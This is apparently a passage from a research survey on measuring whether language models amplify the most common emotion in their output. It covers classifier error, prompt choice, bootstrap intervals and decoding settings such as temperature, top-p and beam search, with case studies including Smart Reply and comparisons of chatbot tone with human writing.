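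Different kinds of classifiers can also disagree about the same text. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 short stories that evoke an emotion without naming it. In one, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. VADER, a program that scores valence from a word list, gave stories of rage and grief slightly positive median scores and stories of amazement and admiration negative ones. A neural classifier trained on Reddit comments rated the stories as more emotional than matched neutral versions, but it named the right emotion in only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% of ordinary stories containing emotion words.

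Keeman designed the stories to defeat word lists, so errors on everyday text should be smaller. But the results suggest that if a model began to imply emotions instead of naming them, the emotions in its text could appear to have changed when only the style had.

Even the direction of a result can depend on the classifier. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, scored the same GPT-2 texts about women and men with two sentiment classifiers. VADER rated the texts about women 3% more positive than those about men, while a neural classifier rated them 6% less positive. The disagreement may partly reflect a poor choice of classifier, since the paper describes the neural one as trained on SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions.

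Comparing text with images is riskier still, because it normally takes two classifiers. Suppose 20% of the prompts and 20% of the resulting images are negative. A text classifier with our original error rates would label 18% of the prompts negative. An image classifier that detects 90% of negative images and wrongly flags 20% of the rest would label 34% of the images negative. The 16-point gap comes entirely from the classifiers' errors. Mehta and Buntain's comparison of cheerful prompts with fearful images carries this risk. In a fair test, the same people would label a sample of both, answering the same question about each, such as what a typical reader or viewer would feel.

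### The choice of prompts

Cheerful prompts make a faithful model look cheerful, as in the earlier birthday message example. Taking prompts from real text doesn't solve this problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that such text may already contain biases, which makes it hard to tell whether a skew comes from the model or the prompt.

One solution is to compare a model's continuations of real openings with the original human continuations, as Dhamala and colleagues did with Wikipedia. The openings should come from the same source as the training data, but from texts the model has not seen. If the openings are unusually happy, both sets of continuations should be happier, so the difference between them still reflects the model. But the result applies only to that kind of writing.

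Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five language models to choose between options, such as which of two countries has "better vibes", while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The kind of writing changed the models' choices far more than rewording the question or changing the temperature did. In a smaller exploratory test of emotions and personality traits, the traits differed little between contexts, but the order of the models changed. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval* that the agreement between rankings in that test averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order in every context. A claim that one model is more joyful than another may therefore hold for only one kind of task.

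Results can also depend on the length of the text. Akyürek and colleagues used two sets of prompts to compare the toxicity of GPT-2's texts about women and men. After 10 tokens (words or word fragments), the ratio of toxicity in texts about women to toxicity in texts about men was 1.07 with the first set and 1.27 with the second. After 50 tokens, it was 1.43 with the first set and 1.23 with the second, so the first set now showed the larger difference.

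A table of prompt tone against output tone shows how the prompts influence the output. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) sorts 156 responses this way, but its labels are poorly suited to measuring emotion. The chatbot rated its own answers, and the ratings were for whether an answer took an affirmative or negative position, not for its emotion. For example, "No, you're not a failure" takes a negative position but is comforting.

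### Many outputs from few prompts

Researchers often generate several texts per prompt, but these texts are not independent. Twenty continuations of a sentence about a funeral will mostly be sad, so they provide much less information than continuations of twenty different sentences. Didenko and colleagues quote a standard formula for how much larger this makes the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

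Here $n$ is the number of outputs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. With 100 prompts, 20 outputs each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 2,000 texts give about as much information as 300 independent ones. If 15% of the 2,000 texts are negative, the 95% margin of error is 4.1 percentage points. The usual formula, which assumes that all the texts are independent, would give 1.6.

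Adding prompts helps much more than adding outputs per prompt. Spreading the 2,000 texts over 200 prompts would make them equivalent to about 540 independent texts, whereas even an unlimited number of outputs from the original 100 prompts would be equivalent to only 333. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get more consistent answers, because this can change the average being measured.

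A *bootstrap* gives an interval without an estimate of the correlation. A program draws 100 prompts at random, with replacement, from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the outputs of each prompt together, calculates the metric, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way.

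Even a bootstrap needs a reasonable number of prompts. Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 groups as a common minimum for related methods, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the standard formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Uncertainty about the classifier

The interval should also include uncertainty about the classifier's error rates, which are estimated from a limited number of hand-labelled texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier that judges whether two comments on a scientific paper make the same point. In each of 10,000 rounds, the analysis resamples whole papers and draws new error rates from the range that the 164 hand-labelled pairs allow.

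This uncertainty can be large. Suppose that people label 200 random texts from each source in our first example, and that the classifier labels so many texts that its own sampling error is negligible. The margins of error for the 11-point gap would be:

| Method | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct the classifier's shares | ±8.6 |
| Use the hand labels alone | ±7.8 |
| Combine the hand labels with the classifier | ±5.8 |

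The correction turns out to be less precise than ignoring the classifier altogether. The combined method, a form of *prediction-powered inference*, starts with the share in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it:

$$\text{estimate} = h + \lambda(c_{\text{all}} - c_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $h$ is the share of the hand-labelled sample that people labelled negative, $c_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the same sample that the classifier labels negative, and $c_{\text{all}}$ is the classifier's negative share for all the texts. The weight $\lambda$, about 0.7 in this example, is larger for better classifiers. If the classifier labels a larger share of the sample negative than of the full set, the estimate moves down.

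This method was the most reliable in Fiedler's tests, but it still gave inaccurate results when the classifier was very poor. For the biology answers, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### Variation between training runs

Training usually starts from random numbers and presents the examples in random order, so two models trained on the same data can differ. Suppose that 60% of the training texts are joyful, and that five models trained on them produce 58%, 61%, 63%, 66% and 67% joyful texts. A researcher who had trained only the first would report a reduction, and one who had trained only the last would report amplification. The average is 63%, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the five runs don't establish amplification or reduction. Researchers can't detect this variation by generating more text from one model. The variation matters for a claim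 that a training method amplifies emotion, but not for a claim about one released model.

### A measurement protocol

1. Write down the claim, the emotion labels, the metric and the reference distribution before generating any text.
2. Choose at least 200 random openings from texts of the same kind as the training data that the model has not seen. Keep the human continuations.
3. Generate about five continuations per opening, using the settings that people use in practice. Cut human and model continuations to the same length.
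4. Label all the continuations with the same classifier, without showing it the openings.
5. For each opening, have people label the human continuation and one random model continuation. Shuffle the texts and hide their source.
6. Calculate the detection rate and false-positive rate separately for human and model text. Combine the hand labels with the classifier's labels separately for each source, or use the hand labels alone if the classifier is poor.
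7. Calculate a bootstrap interval by resampling openings, keeping each one's continuations and hand labels together.
8. Repeat the measurement with a different kind of classifier and another set of prompts. If the claim is about a training method, train several models.
9. Publish the raw and corrected shares, the error rates, the intervals, the prompts and the settings. Call the result amplification only if the whole interval for the change in the majority emotion's share is above zero and the repeats agree on the direction.

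## How picking likely text favours the most common emotion

Decoding, the step that picks each word from a model's probabilities, can amplify the majority emotion even when all the probabilities are right.

In the training data from the metrics example, 62% of the texts are positive, 26% are negative and 12% are neutral or mixed. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that a model writes a whole text in one step and has learned these three probabilities exactly. If the program *samples*, meaning that it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 620 of every 1,000 outputs will be positive, 260 negative and 120 neutral or mixed, so the skew will be about the same as in the training data.

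Training pushes a model towards the correct probabilities and penalises it for exaggerating the majority. The penalty for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Here the average penalty is 1.30 bits for a model with the correct probabilities and 1.50 bits for one that exaggerates them to 82%, 15% and 3%.

Measurements on real text roughly agree. *SOL* (2026) compared text from GPT-2-large with WebText, its training data. The gap between them was 0.99 with plain sampling (a temperature of 1) and 2.90 at a temperature of 0.7. With two of the four language models that the study used to compare the texts, the gap was smallest at a temperature of 0.9 instead of 1. The comparison covers text in general, not emotion specifically.

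### Always taking the likeliest answer

*Greedy decoding* takes the most likely option every time. In the example, that is always a positive text, so the share of positive texts rises from 62% in the training data to 100% in the output. If 62% of the training texts were gloomy instead, all of the output would be gloomy.

Greedy decoding makes sense when the goal is to guess what one person would write. Always guessing "positive" is right 62% of the time, while sampling is right only 47% of the time (0.62² + 0.26² + 0.12²). But using greedy decoding for a million people produces texts that are much more alike than what those people would have written.

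The effect also depends on how much the prompt reveals. Suppose that 60 of 100 prompts are cheerful and 40 are gloomy, and that people continue them like this:

| | Positive | Negative | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 60 cheerful prompts | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| People, 40 gloomy prompts | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| People, all prompts | 62 | 26 | 12 |
| Greedy decoding, all prompts | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Greedy decoding exaggerates the majority emotion within each kind of prompt, but the overall share of positive texts falls from 62% to 60%. The most common emotion appears in every output only when the prompts give little indication of which emotion should follow.

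### Temperature and truncation

Temperature allows anything between plain sampling and greedy decoding. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q_e = \frac{p_e^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. The squares of 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12 are 0.384, 0.068 and 0.014, and dividing each by their sum gives 82.4%, 14.5% and 3.1%.

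*Truncation* discards unlikely options instead. *Top-p sampling*, or nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, then drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With $p$ = 0.8, it keeps positive texts (62%) and negative texts, which together reach 88%, and drops the third category. *Top-k sampling* keeps the $k$ most likely options.

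| Setting | Positive | Negative | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 52.8% | 29.6% | 17.7% |
| Temperature 1 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 72.2% | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 82.4% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 1.3% | below 0.1% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| Top-p 0.8 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A temperature of 0.5 gives the "amplified output" in the metrics example, apart from rounding. A perfect model could therefore produce that output just by changing one decoding setting.

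Temperature hits rare emotions hardest. The relative representation ratio of an emotion $e$ against the majority emotion $m$ becomes

$$\frac{R_e}{R_m} = \left(\frac{p_e}{p_m}\right)^{1/T-1}$$

At a temperature of 0.7, this is 0.69 for negative texts and 0.49 for the rarer "other" texts. The value for negative texts falls below 0.8 once the temperature is lowered to about 0.8.

Unlike temperature, truncation preserves the proportions among the options it keeps. Top-p at 0.8 removes only the rarest category and still leaves 42 negative texts for every 100 positive ones. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature never removes an option completely.

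### Common wording and common emotion

This arithmetic is only an illustration, because real decoding works word by word and has no access to emotion labels. Suppose the next word after "The food was" has these probabilities: "great" 22%, "lovely" 20%, "delicious" 20%, "awful" 26% and "fine" 12%. The positive words still add up to 62%, as before, but greedy decoding now picks "awful", the most likely single word. At a temperature of 0.5, the positive share falls slightly to 61%, the negative share rises from 26% to 32%, and the neutral share falls from 12% to 7%.

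Decoding thus favours common *wording*. It amplifies the most common emotion only if people also express that emotion in a few standard ways.

*Beam search* is especially likely to produce standard phrases. It extends several partial phrases at once, keeps the few most likely at each step and returns the most likely one at the end. Suppose that 55% of replies to an invitation begin with "I" and 45% with "Sure". After "I", the most likely next word is "can't", at 40%. After "Sure", it is "thing", at 90%. Greedy decoding starts with "I" and produces "I can't", which has a probability of 0.55 × 0.40 = 22%. Beam search also extends "Sure" and finds "Sure thing", which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.90 = 40.5%.

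Some evidence suggests that positive language is more predictable. Garcia and colleagues found that positive words carry less information than negative ones, so they are easier to guess. But in Dodds and colleagues' ratings, frequent words were barely more positive than rare ones, and *Positivity of the English language* (2011) attributes earlier reports of a stronger link to small and unrepresentative samples. These studies all examined single words, whereas decoding depends on how predictable whole phrases are in context.

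In general, it is hard to calculate how favouring likely words at each step changes the whole text. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) describes temperature as a local adjustment whose effect on generated text "is still not fully understood".

### The email assistant that said "I love you"

In November 2015, Google launched Smart Reply, a feature of its Inbox email app that suggested three short answers to a message. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) reports that an early prototype suggested "I love you" as a reply to almost anything.

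The model had learned from real emails, and it searched for the most likely replies instead of sampling. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common in email, so when an incoming message gave little indication of how to reply, these were the most likely replies. The prototype is an extreme case of greedy decoding with uninformative prompts.

The engineers' solution was to divide a reply's probability by a measure of how common that reply is in general. For example, suppose that the message is "Could you send me the report?" and the probabilities are as follows:

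| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability after any message | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you" | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| "It's attached" | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

"I love you" wins on probability alone, but "It's attached" wins easily on the ratio.

The penalty made the replies more specific but no less positive. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) lists the top ten replies to "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" before and after applying a light version of the penalty. Before, nine were acceptances and one was "What time?". Afterwards, the generic "Yes!" was gone, but all ten were acceptances.

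Kannan and colleagues report that the model had a "strong tendency towards producing positive responses", while refusals such as "I can't make it" usually scored low. They suggest this may be because positive replies are more common in email and because people who decline prefer less direct wording.

The second reason could produce a skew even if people declined as often as they accepted. Suppose half accept, using five phrases with a probability of 10% each, and half decline, using 25 phrases with a probability of 2% each. The five most likely replies are then all acceptances. Polite refusals also tend to be longer, which lowers their probability further, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words.

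The list of permitted replies may have added to the skew. Smart Reply could only suggest sentences from that list, which the engineers compiled from the most frequent ones in the emails. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once, so much unusual wording could never be suggested. The engineers also wanted to exclude inappropriate replies, such as "Leave me alone".

To give users a real choice, Smart Reply replaced the third suggestion with a negative one if at least one of the top two was positive and none of the top three was negative. It found the negative reply by running the model again on negative replies only. For the meeting, the final suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". It likewise added a positive reply when all the suggestions were negative.

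The third suggestion accounted for 20% of all the suggestions people chose. Turning off all the steps that made the three suggestions different lowered the click rate by about 7.5%. Neither figure covers refusals alone, since the third suggestion could also differ in other ways.

Smart Reply is weaker evidence about emotion than it seems from the anecdote. In the rule, "positive" means affirmative, as in replies that begin with "Yes" or "Sure", and "Sure, I'll be there" need not express any joy. Searching for likely replies produced a strong skew, but Kannan and colleagues don't report how many of the original emails were positive, so we can't tell how much of the skew was already there.

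A later version of the system had the opposite problem. In *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017) trained a model to distinguish the real reply to an email from replies to other emails. Common replies often appeared among the wrong answers, so the model learned to avoid them. For the email "Did you manage to print the document?", it suggested "It's printed", "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done". The engineers then added a bonus for common replies, which changed the suggestions to "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't". The first model's bias towards common replies therefore came from how it was trained and searched, and the engineers could increase or reduce it.

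### Positive suggestions from balanced reviews

Arnold and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether decoding amplifies the most common emotion. They built a phone keyboard that suggests phrases and trained its language model on Yelp restaurant reviews, with equal numbers of reviews for each star rating. The keyboard chose the three most likely next words and used beam search to extend each into a phrase.

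They then simulated people retyping other reviews, again with an even mix of ratings. At a chosen point in each review, they compared one of the three suggestions with the next five words the reviewer had written. Three crowd workers judged which was more positive, or whether there was no difference, and the majority decided.

At the beginnings of sentences, the workers judged the suggestion more positive in 164 of 263 cases. In the middle of sentences, they judged it more positive in 112 of the 184 comparisons that weren't ties. When the researchers repeated the test with single words instead of phrases, they found no clear difference.

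The keyboard amplified positive valence, judging by how its suggestions compared with the original phrases. Those phrases came from reviews with the same mix of ratings, so suggestions that merely reproduced the training data should have been less positive about as often as more positive. Arnold and colleagues say that the suggestions reflect a positive bias in the training data, but reproducing the data can't fully explain the result.

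The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear why it did so. Length can't be the reason, since negative reviews are longer than positive ones. The friendly remarks in negative reviews, such as praise for the restaurant before a complaint, don't explain the gap on their own either, since the reviewers' original phrases would include them too.

It could explain the gap in combination with beam search. If reviewers of all kinds use the same few friendly phrases, while each complaint describes a different disaster, the likeliest phrase will usually be friendly. The weaker effect in mid-sentence fits this account, because the words already typed reveal more about what should follow. The single-word result fits too, but it may only mean that a word such as "the" has no sentiment to judge. A direct test would be to sample phrases from the same model at a temperature of 1 and have people judge those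 as well. If the gap disappeared, the search was responsible. (A second experiment tested whether such suggestions change what people write.)

### Decoding settings in older language models

In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) varied the decoding method, which stayed the same in the keyboard example. They used GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model designed to resemble GPT-3, to generate 100 texts per prompt at each of many settings. The prompts included "The man worked as", similar openings about other groups, and sentence openings from Wikipedia.

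Settings that allowed more varied text also produced more negative text. The correlation between variety and the share of negative texts was above 0.83 for the first set of prompts and above 0.90 for the second. Raising top-p from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of negative words from 0.34% to 1.67% in texts about Christians and from 2.26% to 2.63% in texts about atheists.

The same figures show that cautious settings made the groups less equal. Negative words were nearly seven times as common for atheists as for Christians at the lowest top-p, but only 1.6 times as common at the highest. In another comparison, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard rose with temperature from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The women's share was therefore 0.59 times the men's at the lowest temperature and 0.85 times at the highest. Lowering the temperature reduced negative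 text for both groups but widened the gap between them.

It would be natural to conclude that cautious decoding makes text more positive, but a fall in negative text could also mean more neutral text. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, report all three categories. The table gives their results for 2,019 openings in African American English, with beam search as the cautious method and top-p sampling at 0.95 as the varied one:

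| Model | Decoding | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Beam search | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| GPT | Top-p | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-2 | Beam search | 14% | 67% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | Top-p | 20% | 49% | 31% |
| XLNet | Beam search | 4% | 88% | 8% |
| XLNet | Top-p | 14% | 63% | 23% |

Neutral was the most common label throughout, and beam search increased its share while reducing the shares of both positive and negative text. This is consistent with the arithmetic if neutral counts as the majority. Among the emotional texts alone, the positive share did not shift consistently. It was lower with beam search for GPT-2 (56% against 61%), higher for XLNet (67% against 62%) and the same for GPT (57%).

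Text length explains some of the shift toward neutral. In a related test, XLNet's texts averaged 8.1 words with beam search and 16.4 with top-p sampling, including the prompt. A program had labelled the texts using a word list, and shorter texts are more likely to be labelled neutral because they have fewer chances to contain an emotional word.

Regard was more positive when sampling allowed less variety. Sheng and colleagues found that, with top-k sampling at a temperature of 0.7, 30% of GPT-2's texts about women showed positive regard and 21% showed negative regard. With top-p sampling at 0.95, which allows more variety, 17% were positive and 30% were negative.

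Neither study compares the output with the models' training data, so neither can show at which setting the models stop merely reproducing the emotions in that data and start amplifying them. Together they make it fairly clear that cautious decoding removes negative text from these models' output. Whether positive or neutral text replaces it depends on what the researchers measure.

### Errors in the probabilities themselves

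So far we have assumed that the model's probabilities are correct, but real models learn them imperfectly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained 10,000 small language models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Most of the models were less varied than the language they had learned, but those with the least training data were more varied than the language.

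Random error accounts for part of the lost variety. Suppose the true split between two words is 50–50, and one model learns 60–40 while another learns 40–60. They are right on average, but both are more lopsided than the data. This kind of error doesn't systematically favour the majority, which would require a model to be overconfident. If a model assigned 80% probability to positive texts when the correct figure was 62%, even plain sampling would produce 80% positive texts.

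In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) examined overconfidence and other possible causes of amplification in image classifiers, which label pictures instead of generating them. They divided the kinds of object in a set of small photographs into two arbitrary classes. Then they inverted the colours of some pictures, in one experiment 20% of one class and 80% of the other, so that inverted colours were an easy but unreliable clue to the class.

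The classifiers amplified the link between colour and class whenever it was partial. Medium-sized networks amplified it less than smaller or larger ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that small networks rely on the colours because they can't recognise the objects well, while large ones use the colours to become more confident in answers they already have. Amplification and overconfidence rose together in the larger networks but not in the smaller ones, so the two were only weakly related overall.

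Amplification was also strongest early in training, before the networks had learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped the roles and had the networks predict the colours, with the objects as the clue, early training weakened the link instead. Models seem to exaggerate a skew mainly when the clue is easier to learn than the answer.

The equivalent for emotion might be a model that learns that birthdays are joyful before it learns to recognise a sad birthday story. But Hall and colleagues list language modelling among the areas that still need study. Their classifiers always returned the most likely label, so some of the amplification may come from this selection rule rather than from errors in the probabilities.

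### Guidance and randomness in image generators

Diffusion models have their own settings for trading variety against quality. One is the *guidance scale*, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step, the program calculates two corrections to the image, one using the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them.

In Roos and colleagues' experiments, the skew in generated images increased with the guidance scale, from less than that of the training data at low values to more at high values. The researchers attribute this to strong guidance pulling images towards the average for the category, which usually shows the majority trait. For emotion, this would exaggerate whatever sets a category apart, making pictures of birthdays more joyful and pictures of funerals sadder.

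Stable Diffusion also became more skewed when it used more steps. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of portraits that matched the gender stereotype rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. Image quality soon stopped improving, but the skew kept rising. Roos and colleagues did not measure the skew in Stable Diffusion's training data, so these figures show only that the number of steps affects the skew.

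Adding fresh noise during generation made the images more skewed towards the majority, whereas a higher temperature in text helps the minority. Roos and colleagues suggest that the noise moves an unfinished image between possible outcomes, most of which belong to the majority.

### Temperature in newer language models

In recent chatbots, temperature often matters less than you would expect from the arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) generated stories with several versions of OLMo at temperatures from 0.2 to 1 and top-p values from 0.85 to 1. Top-p had no consistent effect, and temperature clearly affected only one version, which was trained on example answers. As the temperature rose, the similarity score between that version's stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9.

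A likely reason is that later training has already concentrated the probabilities. If a model gives a cheerful answer a probability of 99%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises it by only about one percentage point, to 99.99%. The same adjustment moves a probability of 62% by 20 points. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and traced the loss of variety to that training. The trained models could still describe a distribution accurately when asked, but their individual answers didn't follow it.

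*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the average and spread of simulated survey answers were nearly the same across three temperatures.

Temperature still affects some tasks. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had a model choose travel destinations for two kinds of traveller from three airports. In all six combinations of traveller and airport, a higher temperature increased the variety of the answers and reduced the combined share of the five most common destinations.

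*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares language models with human cultural norms, includes the most relevant test for emotion. It varied the temperature of Mistral, an open model, and most of the statistically significant differences were very small. At high temperatures, the model also strayed from the required answer format more often, which limits how far the temperature can be raised. None of these newer experiments compares the emotions in the output with those in the training data, so they can't show whether current models amplify the majority emotion. They do suggest that decoding settings alone explain little of a chatbot's emotional tone once training has narrowed its answers.

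## The emotional mix of current models and the effect of preference training

Chatbots go through further training after they have learned to predict text, and this narrows their answers so much that decoding settings explain little of their tone. Researchers who compared chatbots with human writers found them more positive in some settings and more neutral or more negative in others. (The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, already have successors.)

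Nearly all of these studies compare model output with human text rather than with the model's own training data, so they can't show whether the model amplified the emotions in that data.

### More positive than people

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, let eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek talk among themselves in a chatroom. The simulated speakers took turns, and each had a social role, such as teacher. For comparison, the researchers used two collections of human chats between paid crowd workers. In PersonaChat the workers play invented characters, and in TopicalChat they discuss something they have just read.

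VADER, the word-list program, scored 178,824 generated messages and 319,816 human ones. Every model was significantly more positive than both groups of people, except that OpenAI's o3 matched TopicalChat. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which work through a problem before they answer, were less positive than the other six. In a test with one small Llama model, the tone became steadily more positive as the number of speakers rose above five. Bian and colleagues suspect that the speakers reinforce each other's politeness.

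The generated chats were more agreeable but not more emotional. LIWC, a second word-counting program, counted fewer words of disagreement and negation in them, but also fewer emotion words overall. Message length may explain some of the gap in VADER scores, because VADER adds up the scores of a text's words before scaling the total to between −1 and 1. A long, mildly pleasant message can therefore score higher than a short, delighted one.

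Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, made a closer comparison. They took 8,290 human texts, gave about 500 words of each to 12 models and asked for the next 500. They then compared the result with what the human author had actually written next. A classifier trained on the GoEmotions comments labelled the sentences, sometimes with more than one emotion, so the rows need not add up to 100%. These are the main results for academic writing:

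| Writer | Neutral | Approval | Admiration | Optimism | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.6% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 84.1% | 16.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 20.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.2% | 21.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |

Approval is about eight times as common as disapproval in human academics' writing, about 80 times as common in GPT-4o's, and about 27 times as common in GPT-5 Mini's. Neutral is the most common label in the human academics' text, and all four models reduced its share rather than amplifying it. Across all six kinds of writing in the collection, GPT-4o's text showed approval and admiration at about twice the human rate, a smaller excess than in academic writing alone.

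Models' replies to social media posts also tend to be positive when measured by a count of emotional words. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023), the sentiment of the models' replies rose and fell with that of the Twitter posts they answered. But every model's replies contained a larger share of positive words than the posts did, and a smaller share of negative words when the post was negative.

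Pyreddy and Zaman (2025), in *EmoXpt*, report a much wider gap. They classed 90% of ChatGPT's replies to tweets about AI as positive, compared with 27% of people's comments. This result deserves little weight. They used a program to sort the texts into two clusters by similarity, without labelled examples, then treated one cluster as positive and the other as negative. The clusters could just as well reflect formal and informal text. The replies also date from March and April 2023, and three quarters of the 512 tweets had no human comments.

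### More emotion words of both kinds

When a model revises a text, positive and negative words can both become more common. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after feedback from an expert. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku then revised the same drafts, with and without that feedback.

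Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words with the NRC lexicon, which links English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each category by less than 5%, while the models raised the frequency of positive words by 37–54% and of negative words by 24–38%. The paper's introduction overstates this as roughly a doubling. These ranges put the relative representation ratio of negative words between about 0.8 and 1, so the models shifted the balance towards positive words slightly at most.

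Some of the increase may reflect a denser style. In general revisions, the models used 40–60% fewer pronouns and 57–90% more adjectives. Emotion word lists assign emotions to many adjectives but not to pronouns, so replacing "I think it would be bad" with "a detrimental outcome" raises the density of emotional words without adding feeling.

### Calmer than social media

*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* used about 23,000 Twitter and Reddit posts on climate change. Four models (Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) either replied to each post or continued it as if they were its author. A classifier then assigned one of Ekman's six emotions or neutral. Gemma gave neutral replies to more than half of the Reddit posts in each emotional category.

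Gemma's continuations kept more of the emotion. It continued 34% of the angry posts angrily and 38% of the fearful ones fearfully, but only 10% of the joyful ones joyfully. Some continuations also moved away from neutral, with 60% of the neutral posts gaining an emotion.

The paper is unclear about what happened to anger. It describes a general softening of negative emotions but also reports that the share of anger rose in every case. Its significance tests don't resolve this, because the same seven rows of results appear for both Reddit and Twitter with different emotion labels, so at least one set must be mislabelled. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Discourse* (2025) also found lower emotional intensity in language models' contributions to climate conversations.

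Rephrasing has a similar effect. Warwick Business School's *How Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment* used VADER to score 50,000 tweets before and after GPT-4 rephrased them. Most of the tweets moved towards neutral, whether they started positive or negative.

VADER gives extra weight to capital letters and exclamation marks, so tidying up "I LOVE this!!!" lowers its score even if the words stay the same. Regression to the mean could also contribute. Some tweets have extreme scores only because VADER scored a word wrongly, and almost any rewording will bring those scores closer to the middle. Having people rephrase the same tweets would provide a fair comparison.

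### More negative than actors playing patients

Medical students practise interviews with actors who play patients. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, replaced the actors with ten language models. They took 21 recorded interviews about breathing problems and fed the clinicians' 1,095 questions and remarks to each model in order. Each model also received a profile of the patient's symptoms and history. Adding the average differences to the actors' shares gives this comparison:

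| Emotion | Actors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69.3% | 51.0% |
| Disgust | 13.5% | 20.4% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 13.8% |
| Fear | 2.6% | 9.5% |

Fear grew the most in relative terms, from about 8% to 19% of the emotional answers, while disgust fell slightly from 44% to 42%.

Longer answers give a classifier more chances to detect an emotion, and several models wrote far more than the actors' 12.9 words per turn. Mixtral averaged 89.7 words and had the largest gap in neutral answers, at 28 percentage points. But length can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4o averaged only 11.8 words and its gap was still 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap, at 11 points.

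The content of the models' answers may matter more. The actors used more fillers, such as "um" and "yeah", while the models' answers stayed closer in meaning to the clinician's question. An actor might answer a question about a cough with "Yeah, two weeks", which is neutral. A model might reply "The cough has been bad for two weeks", which gives the same information but sounds more distressed.

### Why the comparisons disagree

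| Source | What the models did | Human text | Measure | Models' text was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues | Chatted in groups | Crowd workers' chats | VADER | More positive |
| Mansfield and colleagues | Continued academic texts | The real continuations | GoEmotions classifier | More approving, less neutral |
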